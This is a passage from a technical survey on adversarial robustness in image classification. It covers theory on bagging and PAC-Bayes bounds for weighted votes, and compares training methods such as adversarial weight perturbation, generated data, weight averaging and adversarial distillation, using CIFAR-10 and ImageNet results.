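A and B each give the same answer at u as at v, so no way of combining them can distinguish the two versions. With a third classifier, a majority vote would be right at both, because only A is wrong at u and only B is wrong at v. For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers may err at each version. If the learner has at most twice that many, the construction has one version that half of them get wrong and another that the other half get wrong, so each classifier again gives the same answer at both.

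More training data doesn't help, because the construction can be made larger for any sample size. It contains so many blocks of inputs, each in its own random order, that a new example almost always comes from a block the learner has not seen, and so many classifiers that RERM is unlikely to return the perfect one. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote over three risk minimisers, each trained on its own part of the data, achieves the best possible order of error whatever the value of d*.

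### PAC-Bayes bounds for weighted votes

The bagging theorems guarantee in advance that a procedure will work. PAC-Bayes theory instead evaluates a particular weighted vote after training. It starts with weights P on the members, chosen without looking at the evaluation sample S of n examples, and compares them with the final weights Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

mean error on D ≤ mean error on S + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ) ) / (2n) ),

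where both means weight the members by Q. KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P and is zero if they are equal. In that case, with 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 3.4 percentage points. The vote's own error is at most twice the members' mean error.

In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) extended this to votes under attack. They replaced the worst perturbation with a random one, drawn from a distribution that may depend on the example, or with the worst of several random ones. The resulting risks are never larger than the true robust error, so an upper bound on either risk is not an upper bound on robust error. The gap can be large if the random perturbations seldom resemble the worst one.

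They tested the bounds on votes over small decision trees that told handwritten 1s from 7s. The trees and the initial weights came from about 7,000 examples, and the final weights from another 5,000. The attacker could change each picture by an l2 distance of 1. To produce the random perturbations, they ran PGD against the vote with its initial weights and added a little noise, 100 times per picture. The next table gives errors in per cent for members that output only a label:

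| Training | One random perturbation: test error | Guaranteed bound | Worst of 100: test error | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.3 | 57.7 | 32.5 | 80.1 |
| With random noise | 15.1 | 35.5 | 19.0 | 53.1 |
| With PGD attacks | 2.1 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 14.3 |

These bounds are far more informative than VC bounds usually are. But the perturbations come from attacks on the initial vote, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who targets the final vote. Ordinary PGD against the final vote gave an error of 2.8% in the last row for both kinds of training. This is close to the test errors in the table, but an attack can only show that the robust error is at least about that large.

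The bound for the worst of several perturbations also does not capture the main benefit of voting. It averages each member's error at that member's own worst perturbation, although in a vote all members receive the same input. When members fail on different perturbations, this average can be high while the vote makes no mistakes. The form of the bound that Viallard and colleagues minimised during training even contains a term that is smaller when the same perturbation is worst for all members.

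Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, bound a majority vote's error under every l2 change to the input within a certified radius. The voters are copies of one network with Gaussian noise added to its weights, and the input also receives noise, as in randomised smoothing. With high probability, the vote's error under attack is at most the share of unaltered training examples that it fails to classify correctly by a chosen margin, plus an explicit term. Both this term and the radius depend on the spectral norms of the layers, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. Jin and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps these norms small, which improved certified robustness with little extra training time. The vote averages over small variations of a single trained network, so the theorem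 doesn't show how much training several networks on different samples would help.

### What is still open for neural networks

The bagging bounds give no meaningful guarantee for today's image classifiers. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 60d/(n + 1) is below 1 only if the VC dimension d is at most 833, and common networks have VC dimensions in the millions or higher. The theorems also cover only two labels, while CIFAR-10 has ten. They are still useful for networks because they identify a mechanism that may work with far less training data than the bounds need to be informative.

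They also assume an exact RERM, which adversarial training only approximates. The comparison between kept and omitted examples still gives a bound when the RERM is inexact. If the members are robustly wrong on an average fraction η of their own training examples, the vote's expected robust error is at most 2η plus a term of order √(d/n). Keeping 2η small requires members that fit their training data almost perfectly, but training a single network long enough to do this causes robust overfitting. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting or improve robustness on new data.

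Existing measurements give some reason for doubt. In Montasser's proof, the robust error of a random draw shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. For Dbouk and Shanbhag's five independently trained ResNet-20 networks, this error was 54%, only slightly below that of a single network. Those networks were all trained on the same images, so training them on different samples might make their failures overlap less.

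Resampling also reduces the data available to each member. Binomial bagging trains each CIFAR-10 member on about 25,000 images. In Montasser's version, which also picks t at random, a member would train on fewer than 20,000 different images on average. Robust accuracy depends strongly on the amount of training data, so each member would probably be less robust than a network trained on the full dataset. Voting would have to make up for that loss before the ensemble could be more robust than the single network.

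The closest experiments leave out one ingredient or another:

- Strauss and colleagues suggested adding adversarial training to their bagged networks but did not test the combination.
- *Strength in Numbers* (2018) found that an ensemble of smaller adversarially trained networks was more robust than one larger network. It attributed the gain to training the ensemble against attacks as if it were a single model, which is the opposite of training members separately.
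- *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020) combined eight adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Trained at a bound of 0.22, they together matched the robust accuracy of a single network trained at 0.5. The networks learned from the full set of 50,000 pictures, so the gain did not come from resampling.

A fair test would use the same adaptive attacks to compare a vote over networks trained on different resamples with a vote over the same number of networks trained on all the data. Averaging can reduce variance, the part of the squared error that varies from one training set to another, but not the part that all the networks share. It would therefore help to know beforehand how much a robust network changes with its training data. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021) estimates this by splitting the training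 set in half and comparing the networks trained on each half.

Small decision trees would allow a cleaner test, because both training and evaluation can be exact. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) presents a true RERM, a solver that finds the tree with the highest adversarial accuracy on the training set if given enough time, which depends strongly on the tree's depth. Groot, the much faster splitting rule that Gerlach and colleagues tested in forests, usually came within 5% of the optimum on training data. Researchers could compare one optimal robust tree with a vote over trees trained on resamples, and use an exact verifier to measure how much of the robust generalisation gap the vote removes.

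## Training methods that narrow the gap

Bagging requires several robust networks, and no one has shown that it narrows the robust generalisation gap for image classifiers. Most methods in use change how a single network trains. A method can narrow the gap by raising adversarial accuracy on test data or by lowering it on training data, but only the first makes the classifier more useful.

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), Stutz, Hein and Schiele compared many methods under the same conditions. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with each method, then measured its robust error at 8/255 on training pictures and on 1,000 test pictures. The table converts some of their results to adversarial accuracy, in per cent. The last column is for the checkpoint kept by early stopping, which they chose using 500 other test pictures:

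| Method | Training | Test | Gap | Test, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 89.3 | 37.2 | 52.1 | 45.4 |
| Weight averaging | 90.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| TRADES | 84.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 46.6 |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat minima) | 53.9 | 41.4 | 12.5 | 43.1 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 56.9 | 45.7 | 11.2 | 46.4 |
| AutoAugment (random changes to training pictures) | 52.1 | 46.0 | 6.1 | 46.5 |
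| Additional unlabelled pictures | 56.8 | 51.1 | 5.7 | 51.1 |

Adversarial weight perturbation cut the gap between training and test accuracy by 40.9 points, of which 32.4 came from lower accuracy on the training images and 8.5 from higher accuracy on the test images. Entropy-SGD left a smaller gap than TRADES (12.5 points against 40.9), but TRADES was more robust on the test set. With early stopping, Entropy-SGD did worse than plain adversarial training.

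A worse fit can be acceptable, since memorising hard pictures does not help a network. Early stopping already prevents much of that memorisation, so the last column is the fairer comparison. In that column, weight averaging, weight perturbation and AutoAugment beat plain training by 1.0 to 1.6 points, but with only 1,000 test pictures, gains this small could be due to chance. Only the additional pictures gave a clear gain, of 5.7 points.

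### More pictures

Researchers use unlabelled images by training an ordinary classifier to label them, then adding them to the adversarial training set. This fits the theory that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, and that the extra examples do not need human labels. However, some of the automatic labels will be wrong, and wrong labels are particularly harmful to robustness.

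An image generator can supply even more pictures. The generators used for CIFAR-10 learn from its training set, so they add no new photographs, but they can produce millions of plausible variations. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), isolated the effect by changing only the share of generated pictures in training. Their network was a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small patches and learns how they relate. It trained for 1,000 epochs with a pool of 50 million generated pictures, and they attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. Test accuracies are in per cent:

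| Share of generated pictures | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 10% | 88.89 | 62.63 |
| 50% | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 90% | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100% | 94.41 | 73.56 |

The best mixture of original and generated images raised adversarial accuracy by 17 points. Part of that gain may come from avoiding robust overfitting, because Wu and colleagues always tested the last checkpoint, and a network trained for 1,000 epochs on only the 50,000 original images could easily have overfit by then. The network trained only on generated images was almost as robust as the best one, so adding the original images helped little.

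Generated images also made long training useful. Without early stopping, the same transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.31% after 2,000 epochs to 72.52% after 6,000.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* measured how far this can go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures. In most of these runs the network saw each picture only once, which left little opportunity to memorise it. One of the formulas they fitted to the results was

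loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The constants B and E are smaller when the generated pictures resemble real ones more closely, so better pictures help even when their number stays the same.

The term E does not shrink as N and D grow, so the formula, converted to accuracy, predicts a ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10 even with perfect generated images. The estimated compute needed to reach human performance is about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024.

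Much of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered test pictures that fooled the best network, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Removing these raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Average human accuracy would be 90.46% if people labelled all the unexamined altered pictures correctly. Three judges from one team are a small sample, but this figure is close to the ceiling that the formula predicts.

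Data augmentation varies the training set without requiring new pictures. AutoAugment randomly applies operations, such as rotations and colour changes, that an automatic search selected in advance. The network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice, so it has less chance to memorise any of them. In Stutz and colleagues' comparison, this almost eliminated robust overfitting, since the last checkpoint was only half a point worse than the best. However, the best checkpoint was hardly better than that of plain training. Augmentation may have helped less than new pictures did because a rotated photograph of a ship still shows the same ship.

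### Flatter minima

The loss on test data is a slightly different function of a network's parameters from the loss on training data. If small changes to the parameters sharply raise the training loss, even this slight difference can make the test loss much higher than the training loss. The difference has less effect at a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the training loss.

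Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a method from 2020, looks for flat minima directly. It adds a third optimisation to adversarial training:

min over θ of max over v of the average, over (x, y), of [ max over z in U(x) of L(θ + v, z, y) ].

Here v is a small change to the parameters θ, with its norm in each layer limited in proportion to the norm of that layer's weights. For every batch, training perturbs the images, shifts the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on those images, and computes the gradient at the shifted parameters. It then uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This favours parameters whose neighbours also have a low adversarial loss.

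The early evidence that AWP finds flat minima came from plots, which can be misleading because rescaling a network's weights can make its minimum look sharper or flatter without changing its predictions. Stutz and colleagues showed this with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Rescaling the weights of their plain network changed this value from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

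They therefore measured how much the adversarial loss rises when each layer's weights change by up to a fixed fraction of that layer's size. They measured flatness in two ways, by averaging the rise over random changes and by searching for the most harmful change. Across all their networks, the average measure had a correlation of 0.85 with adversarial loss on the test set, compared with only 0.54 for the worst-case measure. This was unexpected, because AWP trains against the worst case.

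However, flatness alone is not enough for robustness. The average rise in loss was 1.21 for plain training, 0.35 for AWP and 0.28 for Entropy-SGD, yet Entropy-SGD's test accuracy was 4.3 points lower than AWP's. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence, nearly halved the rise, to 0.65, but added only 1.6 points of test accuracy. It lowered the loss largely by making wrong predictions less confident, which does not improve accuracy.

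*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) reports that an overfitted network predicts labels for altered training images with more certainty than the best checkpoint does. The paper measures certainty by the variance of the logits, so logits of 10, 7 and 4 (variance 6) count as more certain than logits of 8, 7 and 6 (variance 0.67). Like AWP, the method temporarily shifts the parameters, but it does so to reduce certainty before generating the altered images on which the network then trains. In the paper's experiments, this improved robustness and reduced overfitting with several kinds of adversarial training. The theorem linking certainty to robustness covers only a linear classifier after a single update on artificial data.

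AWP remains competitive on small networks. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 50.09% for AWP and 49.40% for SOVR, a method from 2023, using a variant of ResNet-18. SOVR was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, with 81.90% against AWP's 81.11%.

### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the parameters, which follows the network during training. A common rule after each update is

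θ̄ ← 0.995 θ̄ + 0.005 θ,

where θ is the current set of parameters and θ̄ the running average. With these numbers, roughly the last 200 updates have most of the influence. At the end, the researcher discards θ and uses θ̄. Both Bartoldson and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained their networks this way.

Unlike most of the methods that Stutz and colleagues compared, weight averaging raised test accuracy without lowering training accuracy. The final network gained 2.8 points on the test set and 0.7 on the training set, so the gap narrowed slightly because test accuracy improved. Averaging did not prevent robust overfitting, however, and test accuracy still fell from 47.0% at the best checkpoint to 40.0% at the last. This is unsurprising, since late in training the average contains only overfitted networks.

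An ensemble averages its members' predictions, so the compute needed to run it grows with the number of members. Averaging weights instead produces one network, which takes no more compute to run than any other single network.

Averaging the weights of linear classifiers gives the same scores as averaging their outputs, but for neural networks the results can be very different. For example, two small networks might each compute a · max(0, wx) for a single input number x, with a positive output meaning "cat" and a negative one "dog". If the first has a = w = 1 and the second has a = w = −1, the mean of their outputs is x/2, so the ensemble predicts "cat" for positive inputs and "dog" for negative ones. But both averaged weights are 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input and can't separate the two classes.

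Weight averaging normally uses sets of weights from one training run because they are close together, so the network with the averaged weights behaves much like an ensemble that averages the networks' outputs. Independently trained networks may compute similar functions with quite different weights, and averaging those weights can destroy what the networks learned.

Weight averaging also produces a single network of the same shape, so a learner that returns it is proper, whereas an average or vote of several networks may label inputs in a way that no single network of that shape can. Weight averaging therefore cannot replace voting when only an improper learner can robustly learn the hypothesis class, though no practical class of neural networks is known to require one.

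Weight averaging and ensembling can be compared only roughly, because the existing measurements used different training and attacks. With early stopping, weight averaging gained 1.6 points over plain training in Stutz and colleagues' experiments. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments, averaging the scores of four ResNet-18 networks gained 3.4 points over a single network but took four times the computation to run. The two methods can be combined, since each member of an ensemble can have averaged weights.

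### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarial distillation trains a student network to reproduce the probabilities given by a teacher network that is already robust. For an altered picture of a cat, the student's target might be 70% cat and 20% dog instead of 100% cat. The teacher is often much larger, so the student can gain some of its robustness while needing less computation to run.

The results of adversarial distillation depend heavily on the teacher, and a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. Lee and Chung's *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces this to training images that the student cannot learn robustly. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks (six methods, ten random starts each) and examined each at its most robust epoch. All 60 failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For WideResNet-34-10, a larger network, the number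 was 1,559. A large teacher can therefore be confidently correct on images that a small student cannot learn robustly.

A short calculation shows why this confidence does harm. With two labels and cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score for the true label is

p_S − p_T,

where p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to that label. Suppose the student finds nothing useful in a picture and gives 0.5. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient is zero and the picture has no effect on training. If the teacher gives 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, and it stays large until the student finds some way to become confident. The only way left is to memorise accidental details of that picture.

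Lee and Chung prove that training a student to match a teacher's confident predictions on some pictures can ruin its robustness on others too. In their model, a two-layer student can represent one robust feature but not another. If the teacher's predictions are uncertain on pictures that contain only the second feature, the student's robust error on new pictures with the first feature tends to zero. If those predictions are confident, that error is at least about one half. The student still learns the first feature, but an attacker can exploit the details it has memorised to overwhelm that feature.

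The proof requires the number of input dimensions to be at least on the order of the square of the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 is far outside this range, with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 examples, so the experiments matter more than the proof for real images. Lee and Chung built training sets from the learnable CIFAR-10 images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As that share grew, the gap widened for plain adversarial training and for a student with a confident teacher. Test accuracy stayed stable with an uncertain teacher.

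They also compared two teachers on the ordinary training set, using five distillation methods with each. They measured a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable pictures by the entropy of its probabilities, which for ten labels can be at most 2.30. The averages for the final students were as follows, with accuracies in per cent and the last two columns in percentage points:

| Teacher's entropy | Test, PGD | Test, AutoAttack | Gap | Fall from best checkpoint |
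|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 42.46 | 40.68 | 53.20 | 7.23 |
| 1.882 | 54.97 | 50.59 | 28.13 | 0.53 |

If the gap was also measured with PGD, adversarial accuracy on the training set was about 96% with the confident teacher and 83% with the uncertain one. Higher test accuracy would then account for about half of the 25-point reduction in the gap, a much larger share than with AWP or AutoAugment.

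The two teachers differ in size and training as well as confidence, so this pair alone doesn't prove the explanation. But the same pattern held across a wide collection of public robust networks, where students were more robust when their teachers had higher entropy on the unlearnable pictures and tended to be less robust when their teachers had higher adversarial accuracy.

These experiments used one teacher at a time. An ensemble of teachers could supply the uncertainty that a single teacher lacks, because the entropy of averaged probabilities is never lower than the members' average entropy. For example, if one teacher rates a hard picture 98% cat and 2% dog, and another gives the reverse, the average is 50% each. But if all the teachers have learned the correct label of that training picture with high confidence, their average will be just as confident and just as harmful. Adding robust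 teachers would therefore help only if they disagree about the pictures that the student can't learn.

A student's own averaged weights can also act as its teacher. In *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues penalise the student when its probabilities for an altered picture differ from the teacher's for the original. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy by 4 points under ten-step PGD and 3.79 points under AutoAttack, and reduced the gap by 24.64%. If that 24.64% means percentage points, about 20 of them came from lower training accuracy.

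Some methods train towards the network's predictions on pictures altered to make the correct label more likely. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, found that such alterations shift the network's attention from the object to the background, so a confident target may be based on the wrong part of the picture. Removing the background entirely lowers accuracy considerably for some ImageNet classes and raises it slightly for others, so their method estimates for each picture whether the background helps and corrects the target accordingly. They report a significantly smaller gap and better robustness than comparable methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

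### The most robust models

When Bunzel compiled VanillaBench in July 2026, single networks led all four RobustBench lists he examined. Each used MeanSparse, a technique that suppresses small variations in the internal features of a network that has already been trained. The next table compares three of these leaders with large vision transformers from two other papers. Figures are adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent:

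| Dataset and l-infinity bound | RobustBench leader | Large vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78 | 44.07 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12 | 71.0 |

The CIFAR results in the last column are from Wu and colleagues. Their larger transformer also classified 95.76% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, two percentage points more than the RobustBench leader. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and the leaderboard does not always include the strongest published result, as the ImageNet row shows.

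That ImageNet result comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The network has a billion parameters and learned from about a billion captioned web pictures. Because these pictures have no class labels, the network learned to match each altered picture to its caption, as encoded by a CLIP text model that stayed fixed during training.

Training entirely on full-size images would have required far too much computation. Most of the training used 112 by 112 pixel images and one-step attacks, followed by a short period with 224 by 224 pixel images and three-step attacks. In a trial on a smaller transformer, starting with small images cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under attack only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final period on full-size images, accuracy under attack was 39.3%.

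The most robust models thus get their results from larger networks and more data. Ensembles help most clearly with ordinary accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, labels 95.23% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, more than any other model on Bunzel's list for the 8/255 bound.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A larger network isn't always the best use of a fixed amount of computation. An earlier record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, had an adversarial accuracy of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more generated images, and it reached 71.59%. The smaller network also takes less than a third of the computation to run.

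The vision transformers show a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues' base model reached 71.31%, against 70.69% for the WideResNet-70-16, and used 56% as much computation per picture. Their larger model took about 3.25 times as long per training step as the base model. It reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs, while the base model reached 72.52% after 6,000. So at roughly equal training time, the base model was slightly more robust, and it needed much less computation to run.

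None of these comparisons includes an ensemble, and earlier ones that did, such as MRBOOST against larger networks, used much weaker models trained without generated data. The scaling results suggest that a fair modern test would compare one WideResNet-70-16 with an ensemble of three 79-million-parameter networks, which together would take about as much compute to run. Each of the three is already 0.9 points more robust than the WideResNet, and combining them would widen that lead if their failures overlapped only partly.

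Training them would take three times as much computation, however, and a single network trained with that much computation would improve too. A fair test would therefore compare the ensemble with the best single network that takes the same computation to train, and separately with the best one that takes the same computation to run. The two results could differ. The second matters more to a service that labels billions of pictures, because it spends most of its computation running the classifier, and the first matters more to a laboratory that trains many models and seldom uses them.
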